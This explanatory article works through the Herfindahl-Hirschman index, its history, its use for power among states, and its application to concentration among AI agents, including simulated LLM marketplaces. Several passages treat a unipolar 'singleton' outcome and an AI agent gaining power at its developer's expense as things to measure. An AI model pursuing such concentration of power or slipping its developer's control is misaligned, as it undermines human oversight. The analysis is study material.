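# The Herfindahl-Hirschman index as a measure of power concentration among AI agents, and when it approaches one

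## What the index measures and what a value near one means

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how far a few holders control a resource. Economists mostly apply it to industries, where they square each firm's share of sales and add up the squares. The result, usually written H, lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when one firm makes all the sales. (Antitrust agencies multiply it by 10,000.) The index can also be applied to other holders and resources, such as states and their military strength, or AI systems and the computing power they run on.

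The index bears on an old question of whether advanced AI leads to a future shaped by one dominant agent (a unipolar outcome) or by several agents, none of which can overrule the others (a multipolar outcome). The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which may be a coalition. "H approaches one" is a natural way to express the unipolar outcome numerically.

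### Definition and examples

Suppose n agents hold all of some resource between them, and agent i holds the fraction sᵢ. An agent here is whatever the analyst counts as one holder: a running copy of an AI model, the model itself, its developer, a state, a coalition. The shares add up to one, and

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Four equal agents have shares of 0.25 each, so H = 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent give 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and the leader accounts for about nine tenths of that sum. When one agent has 95 percent, H depends only slightly on how the others divide the remaining 5 percent, because small shares add very little once squared. A single rival with all 5 percent gives 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, while fifty rivals with 0.1 percent each give 0.90255.

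With n agents, H is at least 1/n, because the squared gaps between each share and the equal share 1/n add up to H − 1/n, and a sum of squares cannot be negative. H equals 1/n only when all shares are equal. Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, expressed the same relation as H = (c² + 1)/n, where c is the standard deviation of the holdings divided by their mean. H therefore rises when the holdings become more unequal and when there are fewer holders.

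The reciprocal, 1/H, is the effective number of agents, or the number of equal-sized agents that would produce the same H. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) credits this reading to the economist M. A. Adelman, who proposed it in 1969. Four equal agents give a value of 4. The 70/20/10 group gives 1.85, so it is more concentrated than an even split between two agents. The agent with 95 percent and its rivals give about 1.1.

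Some analysts use the normalised form (H − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n), so that the scale starts at zero whatever the number of agents. Four equal agents then score 0, the 70/20/10 group scores 0.31 and a 95/5 split scores 0.81. But two equal agents and a thousand equal agents both score 0, so the score no longer reflects the number of agents. More strangely, adding a fourth agent that holds nothing to the 70/20/10 group leaves H at 0.54 but raises the normalised form from 0.31 to 0.39. This seems a good reason to use plain H for AI agents, since an idle extra copy might cost almost nothing. The choice hardly matters near the top of the scale, because the normalised form falls short of one by (1 − H)/(1 − 1/n), so with two or more agents both versions approach one together.

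H is also the probability that two units of the resource, picked at random with replacement, have the same holder. The chance that agent i holds the first unit is sᵢ, and the chance that it holds both is sᵢ². Adding sᵢ² over all agents gives H. In the 70/20/10 group, two random units share a holder 54 percent of the time. Ecologists use the same calculation, which they call the Simpson index, to find the chance that two organisms drawn from a habitat belong to the same species. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a blog post on the history of the measure, quotes the economists Adajar, Berndt and Conti, who trace this connection. They argue that it partly defends the index against the charge that squaring is arbitrary, but concede that the link from H to market power remains "ambiguous".

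### Where the index came from

Albert Hirschman devised the index for *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book about how a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political influence. He needed to measure how concentrated a country's imports and exports were. He wanted to capture what he called "control by the few", which he saw can arise either when many producers have very unequal outputs or when there are very few producers. The measures of inequality then in use did not suit him, because a measure of inequality registers only the first case.

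Hirschman took the square root of the sum of squares. Five years later Orris Herfindahl, a doctoral student at Columbia University, used the sum without the root to study American steelmaking, and mentioned Hirschman's earlier work in a footnote. His dissertation, *Concentration In The Steel Industry* (1950), was not published until June 2021, but the index spread much sooner, largely because Rosenbluth praised it as "ingenious" and named it after Herfindahl. In 1961 Rosenbluth corrected this, with some embarrassment, and credited Hirschman. By then other economists had started calling it a Gini index, after the Italian statistician whose measure of inequality it was meant to improve on. Hirschman set out the chronology in a short 1964 note, which Conversable Economist quotes. He had searched the literature for a predecessor and found none, yet the index was named after either Gini, who had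 not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it.

### Why H approaches one only if the top share does

Write m for the top share, the share of the largest holder. H is at least m², because the leader's square is one of the terms in the sum and no other term is negative. H is also at most m. Each term is sᵢ × sᵢ; replace one of the two factors by m, which is at least as large, and the sum becomes m × (s₁ + … + sₙ), which is m. So

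m² ≤ H ≤ m.

H approaches one exactly when the largest share, m, does. Since m lies between H and one, it must approach one if H does. Conversely, if m approaches one, so does m², and H must too because it lies between m² and one.

H approaches one only if the rivals' combined share of the total shrinks towards zero. A rising top share is not enough. If it climbs forever towards 80 percent, H eventually climbs too but never passes 0.68. It is also not enough for each rival to become negligible. If a leader holds 40 percent and a million rivals split the other 60 percent evenly, each rival is tiny compared with the leader, but H is only about 0.16.

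The bounds can also be used in reverse, to limit the possible values of the top share m given a reported H. The top share can never exceed Hirschman's square root, √H. Its smallest possible value depends on how the other holdings are distributed. When H is above one half, m is smallest if a single rival holds all the rest.

| H | Effective number | Smallest possible top share | Upper limit of the top share |
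|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 72.4% | 77.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The row for 0.90 comes from a quadratic equation. With two agents, H = m² + (1 − m)², and setting this equal to 0.9 gives 2m² − 2m + 0.1 = 0. The larger root is m = (1 + √0.8)/2, or about 0.947. If many tiny agents hold the remainder, their squared shares add almost nothing to H, and m is close to √0.9, or 0.949.

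H is ambiguous when it is low but not when it is high. An H of 0.25 could mean four equal agents, or one agent with nearly half the power and many others with tiny shares. An H of 0.9 means that one agent has just under 95 percent of the power, however the rest is divided.

When H is near one, the shortfall 1 − H is about twice the combined share of everyone except the leader. An H of 0.9 therefore means the leader holds about 95 percent, and an H of 0.99 leaves the others about half a percent. If the others hold r in total, the leader's share is m = 1 − r. The leader's square is 1 − 2r + r², and the squares of the others' shares add between 0 and r². So 1 − H lies between 2r − 2r² and 2r − r², which is about 2r when r is small. In terms of random draws, when two units have different holders, it is nearly always because one of them belongs to someone other than the leader. Either draw can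 produce that unit, so the probability of different holders, 1 − H, is about 2r.

This result does not depend on squaring the shares. If they are cubed instead, the sum lies between m³ and m², where m is the largest share, so it too approaches one only if m does. The choice between squares and cubes matters only for values in the middle of the scale.

### How H changes when agents grow at different rates

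Suppose agent i's holding grows at the proportional rate gᵢ, say 0.5 for 50 percent a year. The total then grows at

ḡ = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ,

the average growth rate weighted by shares, since a large holder's growth adds more to the total than a small holder's. A share is a holding divided by the total, so its proportional growth rate is the holding's rate minus the total's:

rate of change of sᵢ = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

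An agent gains share when it grows faster than this average, so an agent growing 50 percent a year still loses share if the average is 60 percent.

The rule for H follows in one step, because the square of sᵢ changes at 2sᵢ times the rate at which sᵢ itself changes:

rate of change of H = 2 × [s₁²(g₁ − ḡ) + s₂²(g₂ − ḡ) + … + sₙ²(gₙ − ḡ)].

The expression for H's rate of change weights each agent's growth relative to the average by the square of its share. In the 70/20/10 group, the weights are in the ratio 49 to 4 to 1, so whether H rises depends mostly on whether the leader grows faster than the average. For two agents, the expression simplifies to 2s(1 − s)(2s − 1)(g₁ − g₂), where s is the first agent's share. It is positive when the larger agent grows faster and negative when the smaller one does.

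H can fall while a new dominant agent is rising, as when agent A stays at 90 units while agent B starts with 10 and doubles every year.

| Year | A holds | B holds | Top share | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% (A) | 0.82 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 69% (A) | 0.57 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 53% (A) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 90 | 160 | 64% (B) | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90 | 640 | 88% (B) | 0.78 |
| 8 | 90 | 2,560 | 97% (B) | 0.93 |

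At the start, A's square makes up almost all of H, 0.81 out of 0.82. As B grows, A's share shrinks and its square falls quickly. B's square starts at 0.01 and for the first few years is too small to make up the loss. H reaches its minimum during the fourth year, when the two shares are equal, and then rises as B's square grows. An observer who followed only H would have seen power disperse steadily for three years, even though the process ended with one agent holding 97 percent.

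H depends only on the sizes of the agents' shares, not on which agent holds each one. It is nearly the same in years 0 and 6, at 0.82 and 0.78, even though a different agent has the largest share. Judging where H is heading also requires the agents' growth rates and some reason to think that the differences between those rates will last.

### Where H disagrees with the Gini coefficient and the top-k share

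Two familiar alternatives are the Gini coefficient and the top-k share. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all holders have the same amount and close to 1 when one holder among very many has nearly everything. The top-k share is simpler. It is the combined share of the k largest holders, often the largest four.

The Gini coefficient does not distinguish between two agents that each hold half of a resource and a hundred agents that each hold one percent. It is 0 in both cases because the shares are equal, even though power is much more concentrated in the first. H is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and the combined share of the top two agents falls from 100 percent to 2 percent.

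Rosenbluth distinguished concentration from inequality. When one firm produces an industry's whole output, concentration is at its maximum, but inequality is zero because there are no other firms to compare it with. In his more practical example, an index of inequality may show that 10 percent of the firms in an industry control 95 percent of its output, but that 10 percent could be one firm or a hundred, and competition is much more likely with a hundred. He also distinguished concentration from size. A monopolist in a tiny industry is a tiny firm, but the industry's H is still 1.

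The top-k share responds to the number of holders, but it ignores how the top k divide their part among themselves. Conversable Economist gives the example of an industry in which one firm has 50 percent of sales, three have 10 percent each and twenty have 1 percent each. The top four hold 80 percent, the same as in an industry where four firms have 20 percent each. If twenty firms with 1 percent each also make up the rest of the second industry, H is 0.282 for the first and 0.162 for the second, which correspond to effective numbers of 3.5 and 6.2 firms.

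The choice of k can change which of two real industries ranks as more concentrated. Rosenbluth found that in 1947 the three leading American cigarette makers held a larger share of their industry's fixed assets than the three leading car makers did of theirs, but the largest car maker held a larger share than the largest cigarette maker. Such reversals seem to be mild in ordinary data. When he ranked 26 industries by the share of the largest firm and then by the share of the largest four, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.914.

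Ahern and Kong argue that H gives too much weight to how evenly firms divide a market and too little to how many firms there are. With a measure that weights the two equally, they find that the concentration of employment fell between 1990 and 2020, whereas widely cited evidence based on H shows it rising, so even the direction of the trend depends on the formula. H is still insensitive to the number of firms when it is near one. If the leader has 95 percent, H is about 0.90 whether there is one rival or five thousand. This doesn't matter for deciding whether a single agent dominates, but it would matter a good deal to someone worried about what the small agents could do, since each is a separate source of trouble.

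### A share of what, among whom

Each value of H applies to one resource and one set of agents, and changing either can move it from one end of the scale to the other. In August 2026, Akimitsu calculated H for successive layers of the AI supply chain. On the scale from 0 to 1, H was about 0.115 for the usage of frontier models, 0.141 for cloud computing, 0.417 for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), and 0.81 for the advanced packaging that joins chips and memory. It was exactly 1 for the machines that print leading-edge chips, because one company makes them all. The effective number of agents was therefore about nine for model usage, seven for cloud computing, and one for these machines. The type of agent also varies. Akimitsu counts companies for chips but countries for gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, for which H is about 0.98.

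Drawing the market's boundary wider or narrower can reverse the trend in concentration. If a country has ten towns of equal size, each with its own single shop, H is 1 within each town and 0.1 nationally. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade, H falls to 0.5 within each town but rises to 0.275 nationally, because the chain now has half of all sales and each old shop has a twentieth. Something like this may have happened in the United States. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell.

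A share of a resource may not amount to power. The link is exact in one textbook model, Cournot competition, where firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. In that model, a firm's profit margin as a fraction of the price equals its share divided by the price elasticity of demand (how strongly buyers react to the price). The average margin, weighted by share, is H divided by that elasticity, so H is proportional to the average power to charge more than cost. Outside the model, the inference from H to power is much weaker. Akimitsu repeats a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that concentration may have risen simply because more efficient firms won customers.

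*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing measures of structural power into six families, and concentration measures such as H are only one of them. Another family is based on an agent's position between others, for instance whether goods or information must pass through it. A third, from game theory, measures how often an agent's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

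The game-theoretic measures can differ sharply from shares. Suppose that agents vote with their shares and a simple majority decides. With shares of 51 and 49 percent, H is 0.5002, close to the two-agent minimum of 0.5, but the first agent wins every vote, so H calculated over decisions won is 1. With shares of 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two agents can outvote the third, so all three have equal voting power. H is 0.48 over shares but one third over voting power. Whether an agent needs 51 percent or 99 percent of a resource to get its way depends on the rules and the setting, and cannot be inferred from H.

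Finally, an analyst has to decide when to count two agents as one. If agents with shares a and b merge, or start to act as one, H rises by 2ab, the difference between (a + b)² and a² + b². For example, three agents with 40, 40 and 20 percent have an H of 0.36. If the two large ones form a lasting coalition, H rises to 0.68, even though no resources have changed hands.

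## Measuring power among states, and deciding who counts as one agent

Hirschman built his index to study how one state gains influence over another through trade. Political scientists later applied squared shares directly to the strength of states, which is the closest precedent for applying H to AI agents. Their work is useful both for its results on war and because they had to decide what to include in a share and who counts as a holder.

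### The concentration index for the great powers

In 1973 the political scientists Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, proposed an index they called CON. To calculate it, they take the standard deviation of the states' shares and divide it by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of states, which occurs when one state holds everything. With N states this comes to

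CON = √[(H − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N)],

the square root of the normalised index from the previous section. CON is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. A score of 0.33 means a third of the concentration possible in a system of that size.

The data came from the Correlates of War project, which compiles statistics on states and their wars since 1816. The project measures a state's capability by six indicators: military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. A state's overall share is the average of its shares of the six indicators. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey had already used CON in a 1972 study of whether the distribution of capability among the great powers affects how much they fight.

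Ray and Singer normalised H because the number of great powers was small and kept changing. Plain H cannot fall below 1/N, so it can be high merely because there are few states. Three equal states have an H of 0.33, slightly higher than the 0.32 for five states with shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. CON, the normalised index, is 0 for the three equal states and 0.39 for the five.

Ray and Singer also wanted CON to rise when weak states join. Suppose one state has 90 percent of the military aircraft and the others split the rest evenly. With two others, CON is 0.85. With four others, it rises to 0.875, although H falls from 0.815 to 0.8125. They argue that a fifth of the states now hold what a third held before. This seems defensible for states, since they aren't founded to change an index. It is much less attractive for AI agents, for the reason already given about idle copies. In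 another of their examples, ten newcomers with 0.1 percent each join five equal states. H barely changes, from 0.200 to 0.196, but CON rises from 0 to 0.37.

The choice between H and CON matters less near the top of the scale. If one of a hundred states holds 95 percent of the power and the others split the rest equally, H is about 0.90 and CON about 0.95. The square root in CON roughly undoes the squaring in H, so a CON near one is close to the leader's share.

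The forecasting model International Futures (IFs) still uses the Ray and Singer formula to calculate power concentration, in four versions, for the great powers only.

### What a share of capability contains

Averaging over six indicators makes it hard for the composite index to approach one. If one state has all the soldiers and another has all the steel, H is 1 for each resource, but averaging the two resources gives each state a share of half, so the composite H is 0.5. A state with a composite share of 95 percent must have at least 70 percent of every indicator, because its six shares must add up to 570 percent and any five of them can contribute at most 500.

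These indicators suit AI agents poorly because three of the six count people: soldiers, inhabitants and city dwellers. An agent with no people could control all military spending, all energy and all steel and have a composite share of only 50 percent. H would be at most 0.5, even if that agent could do whatever it liked. The indicators made sense for 1816 to 1965, when a large population meant workers and recruits. Anyone who applied CON to AI developers or AI systems would have to choose new indicators, and the result would depend heavily on that choice.

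A single indicator can also misrepresent change. Russett (1967) used only population data in *Is There a Long-Run Trend Toward Concentration in the International System?* and found that large nations had not grown faster than small ones in the preceding decades and that concentration had hardly changed. Measures of military and industrial strength changed much more over the twentieth century, so population figures alone would not have shown the rise of the two superpowers.

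Measured concentration also depends on which states are included. Singer and his colleagues took their list of great powers from the consensus of diplomatic historians, without a numerical threshold. *Measuring national power* (2004) shows, with proofs and a study of the great-power data, that changes in the comparison group create errors in the capability measure. Suppose three powers have 50, 30 and 20 units of capability. If historians drop the weakest from the list, the strongest power's share rises from 50 to 62.5 percent and H rises from 0.38 to 0.53, though no state's capability has changed. A similar jump would occur in an index of AI developers if its compiler stopped counting the smaller ones.

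### Concentration and war

Theorists disagreed about whether two dominant powers or several would keep the peace better. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued for several, because a state's opponent on one issue would be its ally on another and no single rivalry would absorb its attention. Kenneth Waltz argued for two, because each superpower could deter the other and restrain its own allies, while having more powers would make miscalculation more likely.

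In 1984 Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, tested part of this with the CON series and with a simpler measure, the two strongest states' combined share of all great-power capability. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 between 1815 and 1965. Both were lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War. The top two had more than half of the capability about 66 percent of the time, and Wayman called those years bipolar in power. (This is a long way from one dominant state. If two of five powers have 25 percent each and the other three are equal, H is only 0.21.)

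Wars broke out at about the same rate in both kinds of period. The less concentrated years made up 34 percent of the total and had 27 percent of the wars, a difference that was not statistically significant. But three quarters of the wars that began in the less concentrated years were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began in the more concentrated years were small. Wayman argues that a power that does not need its allies can refuse to support them. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary, so it was drawn into Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia.

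I would not put much weight on the exact proportions.

 They rest on about thirty readings taken at five-year intervals, and the correlation shrinks when the cut-off points change.

Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found no consensus in earlier research on how concentration relates to war, and offered a reason. Balance-of-power theories predict that war becomes steadily more frequent as concentration rises, while preponderance theories predict that it becomes steadily less frequent. He found an inverted U, with the most wars at middling concentration, so studies that mainly covered opposite sides of the curve would reach opposite results.

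Mansfield also separated CON into the number of great powers and the inequality among them. Both influenced war, and the effect of each depended on the level of the other. CON combines the two as c/√(N − 1), where c is the standard deviation of the holdings divided by their mean, as in Rosenbluth's version of H. A CON of 0.5 can mean five states with c = 1 or three states with c = 0.71, and Mansfield's result implies that the two groups need not be equally prone to war.

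*Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010) reviews almost four decades of research on how the two are related, and cites a then-recent book that called CON "the single most potent predictor of interstate conflict". Whatever the historical relationship is, it is weak evidence about H near one, because no state has ever held nearly all the capability of the great powers. At H = 1 there is only one great power, so war between great powers is impossible by definition, but civil war and repression are still possible.

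### When half the shares give all the power

CON measures resources that a state could turn into influence. How much influence the state gets depends on how the parties settle things, and the difference between resources and influence is easiest to calculate when they vote. The earlier examples of 51/49 and 49/49/2 used a measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. In this measure, voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter brings the coalition's total up to a majority, and a voter's power is the fraction of all orders in which that voter is pivotal.

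If two voters hold 51 and 49 percent of the votes, the larger voter is pivotal in either order. With three voters holding 49, 49 and 2 percent, the second voter in the order is always pivotal, and each voter comes second in two of the six orders.

A more important case for AI is one large agent facing many tiny ones. Suppose the large agent has a share m below one half. It is pivotal when the agents ahead of it hold less than half of the total but reach half once its share is added, so their combined share must lie between ½ − m and ½, a range of width m. That combined share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − m, so the large agent's voting power is m/(1 − m).

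| Leader's share | Leader's voting power | H over shares | H over voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 67% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 45% | 82% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 49% | 96% | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Just over 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Under majority rule, H over voting power approaches one as the leader's share approaches half, while H over shares is still only 0.25. Someone who waited for H over shares to approach one would notice the takeover far too late.

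A different voting rule can reverse the error, so that H computed from shares overstates the concentration of power. If every decision must be unanimous, the last voter in line is always pivotal, so agents with shares of 98, 1 and 1 percent have equal power. H is 0.96 when computed from their shares and 0.33 when computed from their voting power.

The calculation treats every order as equally likely, which ignores which agents are willing to vote together. If the two agents with 49 percent are enemies and never vote together, the agent with 2 percent settles every vote, so H computed over actual influence is close to one and the smallest agent holds nearly all the influence. This seems a serious limitation for states, whose coalitions depend heavily on friendship and hostility, and probably for AI agents too.

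### Who counts as one agent

Wayman directly tested how much the choice of unit matters. He measured the strength of separate states, and also grouped the great powers into blocs in which every member had a defence pact with every other. He then divided the number of blocs plus unattached powers by the number of great powers. This alliance measure had a correlation of only 0.12 with CON, so the concentration of power among states gave almost no information about how far they had combined.

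The two also related differently to war. The great powers drew together into fewer blocs before wars in the twentieth century, but their blocs tended to break up before wars in the nineteenth. Neither pattern shows what caused what, as Wayman acknowledges, because states choose their alliances partly according to the wars they expect.

When a group of agents merges, H rises by twice the sum of the products of each pair's shares. Ten equal agents form 45 pairs, each with a product of 0.01. If all ten act as one, H rises by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1, even if none of them transfers any resources.

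If every holder of power splits into k equal parts, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) falls to 1/k of its old value. Ray and Singer thought this property reasonable for industries but doubted that it suited power among states. The property matters a great deal for AI because a single model can run as thousands of copies. If four models do 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of some kind of work, through 1,000 equally productive copies in all, H is 0.30 when each model counts as one agent and 0.001 when each copy does.

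| What counts as one agent | Shares | H |
|---|---|---|
| Each running copy | 1,000 copies with 0.1% each | 0.001 |
| Each model | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 |
| Each developer, if one made the two largest models | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.54 |
| Each state, if the two largest developers share one | 90%, 10% | 0.82 |
| A coalition of the two states | 100% | 1 |

Every row describes the same work by the same machines. H can only rise from one row to the next, since each merger adds a positive amount to it, so anyone can get a high value by grouping agents broadly enough. Anyone who claims that H is approaching one therefore needs to justify what they count as one agent.

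A group can sensibly be counted as one agent if its members would still act together when their interests conflict. Copies of a model share their weights (the numbers that training produces) and may have correlated goals, but two copies that work for opposing sides in a lawsuit act against each other. Counting them as one agent makes sense if something would override their instructions and coordinate them. A developer is a better unit to count if it can redirect or shut down all its copies, and a state is better still if it can command the developer and does so.

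Legal ownership is a poor guide to who counts as one agent. Abeltino and colleagues distinguish the ultimate controllers at the end of an ownership chain from the intermediaries who pass control along. Someone who owns 51 percent of a holding company that owns 51 percent of a developer is entitled to only 26 percent of the developer's profits, but can win the vote at both levels. Two developers with the same ultimate controller might therefore count as one agent.

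Coalitions are harder to classify, because they can look united until something tests them. On Wayman's alliance measure, the Holy Alliance of 1820 made the great-power system unipolar, so H over blocs would have been 1, but France and Russia fought each other in the 1850s. In 1955 Britain, France and the United States formed a bloc, and the next year the United States made the other two give up their seizure of the Suez Canal. Suez could be evidence that the bloc was not a single agent, since its members wanted different things, or that it was, since the strongest member got its way. The second reading seems better if the question is who can overrule whom.

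All-or-nothing grouping is avoidable. Let cᵢⱼ stand for how far agents i and j act as one, from 0 for full independence to 1 for complete unity, with every agent fully united with itself. Adding up cᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs gives ordinary H when different agents are independent and 1 when they are all united. For n equal agents with the same c between any two, the sum is

1/n + c(1 − 1/n).

Ten agents with a coordination level of c = 0.5 score 0.55. For a million copies, the score is almost equal to c, so it depends on how far the copies coordinate and hardly at all on how many there are. Nobody has a good way to measure c, and past cooperation may not predict it.

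Bostrom's concept of a singleton depends on who makes the final decisions, however resources are divided. Ten equal states under an effective world government would be a singleton, although H would be 0.1 measured over states and 1 measured over final decisions. Conversely, if one state held 95 percent of the world's resources but had an internal struggle over who commands them, H over states would be above 0.9 with no single agency in charge.

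### A proposed index with more than one resource

Some political scientists object to any measure that reduces power to a quantity of resources. Money and computing power have no effect until somebody uses them, and they may work on one opponent but not another. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) takes up this objection and proposes a composite index for the groups that shape AI.

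The political scientist Robert Dahl viewed power as a relation between two parties. On this view, a description of A's power over B includes A's bases (the resources it can draw on), its means of using them, the scope of B's behaviour that it can affect, and how much it changes the probability of each action. A fuller description also includes what A gives up to exert the influence and what B gives up by complying. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H), when calculated from shares of compute or revenue, covers only some of the bases and none of the other items. For example, a government may own few AI chips but can pass a law that changes what every chip owner does.

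The proposal begins with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. There are twelve directed relations between them, each with six entries, which makes 72 entries to break down into indicators. To choose the indicators, Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers settle.

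The paper presents a framework but no scores, and leaves the final choice of groups, indicators and data sources to the experts. It concludes that the technology sector is gaining power over the rest, but bases this on general trends such as private investment and the spread of capable models. It also warns that the entries may not be comparable. If so, there may be no defensible way to add them up into a single number that could approach one.

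The unit problem also arises here, because treating the technology sector as one actor hides the difference between a sector with one giant and a sector with twenty rivals, which H would otherwise measure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of their groups is uniform and suggest that a final version could split the sector into individual companies. The index is meant to cover the people and organisations that shape AI systems, so the systems themselves are not on the list. If an AI agent gained power at its developer's expense, the index would either miss the gain or credit it to the developer.

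## AI agents competing in simulated markets

Simulated markets avoid some of these difficulties. The experimenter decides in advance what counts as an agent, records every transaction, and can run the market again with one rule changed. Researchers have recently filled such markets with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and a few have measured how concentrated the markets become. The AI agents are sellers competing for work in some of these experiments and customers in others, where concentration arises among the suppliers they choose.

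### Users who learn which model to ask

Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, apply the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) to language models' shares of user queries. They are not the group behind the AI Power Disparity Index. They criticize ordinary benchmarks for testing each model alone, when a model's success in use also depends on its rivals and on users' past experience.

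Seven models first answered 500 factual questions, and their answers were scored. Ten simulated users then asked the same questions. At each step, five of the users each receive a question and pick a model to answer it. Six models compete for the first 100 steps, enough to cover all 500 questions, and the seventh joins for the next 100.

Each user has a probability of choosing each model. After every answer, the user updates these probabilities based only on whether the answer was correct, so a model that answers correctly gets more of that user's questions. Users also make a few random choices, so models they rarely choose still get some questions. The article describes the updating only in words, and the formula is in the published code.

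Kim and colleagues ran the market with two different late entrants. Qwen3, the best model on the benchmark, entered a market with fairly even shares. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a middling score, entered a market that Qwen3 already led. The right-hand column below gives what H would be if each model's share were proportional to its benchmark score.

| Market | Observed H | H with shares proportional to scores |
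|---|---|---|
| Six models, before Qwen3 enters | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Seven models, after Qwen3 enters | 0.243 | 0.180 |
| Six models, before DeepSeek V3.2 enters | 0.318 | 0.216 |
| Seven models, after DeepSeek V3.2 enters | 0.379 | 0.180 |

Squaring and adding the published shares reproduces all four observed HHI values. After Qwen3's entry, for example, the shares were 36.0, 29.4, 11.6, 6.6, 6.4, 5.6 and 4.4 percent. Their squares are 0.1296, 0.0864, 0.0135, 0.0044, 0.0041, 0.0031 and 0.0019, which add up to 0.243.

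H rose both times, even though a new competitor had entered. Whether an entrant should raise or lower H depends on its size. If it takes a share e and every incumbent loses business in the same proportion, the new H is e² + (1 − e)²H, which is lower than the old H when e is below 2H/(1 + H). In the first market that threshold is 32.5 percent, so Qwen3, with 36 percent, would have raised H slightly, to 0.209. In the second it is 48 percent, so DeepSeek V3.2, with 12 percent, would have lowered H from 0.318 to 0.260.

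The rest of the rise came from changes among the incumbents. In the first market, Kimi K2.5 had 29.4 percent of queries in both halves, while the combined share of the five weaker incumbents fell from 70.6 to 34.6 percent. In the second, Qwen3's share rose from 51.6 to 57.8 percent even though it had one more rival.

Kim and colleagues present the second market as evidence that a newcomer struggles once a market is concentrated. The figures support this only weakly, since DeepSeek V3.2 got 12 percent of queries, close to the 13.2 percent its benchmark score would have warranted. Learning seems a better explanation for the rise in H, because by the second half users had found out which models answered well and might have abandoned the weak ones even without a new entrant. The experiment did not include a run with only the original six models, which would have separated the two explanations.

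Each scenario also seems to have run only once. The article reports no repeats or error bars, and every published share is a multiple of 0.2 percent (one query in 500), which would be unlikely if the shares were averages over several runs. A second run could give quite different results, because there are ten users and their early experiences affect their later choices.

It is also unclear whether H would settle at 0.379 in this market. Each user asks about 50 questions in each half, and no prices or capacity limits stop everyone from moving to Qwen3. If users chose an agent at random a tenth of the time and asked Qwen3 the rest of the time, Qwen3 would get 91 percent of queries and H would be about 0.84.

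### Workers that can take many jobs at once

A human freelancer has limited hours, but the owner of a software agent can take on more work by running more copies of it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies how this affects a simulated freelance platform called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve one of its skills. The platform cannot observe skill, so it ranks bids by price and by the agent's reputation for that type of job. Good work raises an agent's reputation, which helps it win more jobs.

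In one set of simulations without language models, Chiu and colleagues had 100 agents act at random and averaged the results of 20 runs. When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate number of them. This effect was strongest when all jobs were of one type, in which case the researchers report that "a single agent can dominate the entire market". Inequality fell as the number of job types grew, from a Gini coefficient of 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64.

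A Gini coefficient of 0.70 is well below the 0.99 that a monopoly among 100 agents would give, but it is compatible with very different values of H. For example, H is 0.03 if 30 agents share the work equally and the other 70 get none, but 0.50 if one agent has 71 percent of the work and the other 99 share the rest equally. A coefficient of 0.24, by contrast, limits H to about 0.07. These runs therefore show that variety keeps concentration low, but the published averages are not enough to determine how high it went without variety.

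Variety helps because reputation on this platform belongs to one type of job. An agent that dominates translation starts with no advantage in bookkeeping. Suppose there are T equally valuable types of job and chance picks one of n agents to win all the work of each type. Two randomly chosen units of work are of the same type with probability 1/T, in which case they certainly have the same winner. Otherwise they have the same winner with probability 1/n. On average, then,

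H = 1/T + (1 − 1/T)/n.

With 100 agents, H is 1 when there is one type of job and about 0.025 when there are 64, even though a single agent monopolizes each type. H is low with 64 types because different agents win different types. If one general-purpose system were best at all 64, it could win every job, and H would then be 1.

Chiu and colleagues then replaced the random agents with language models. Eight models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated the market ten times. Among the models, shares of the work ranged from 3.7 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 15.0 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. The published shares add up to 101.3 percent. Scaled to total 100, they give an H of 0.113, barely above the minimum of 0.10, which ten agents reach when their shares are equal.

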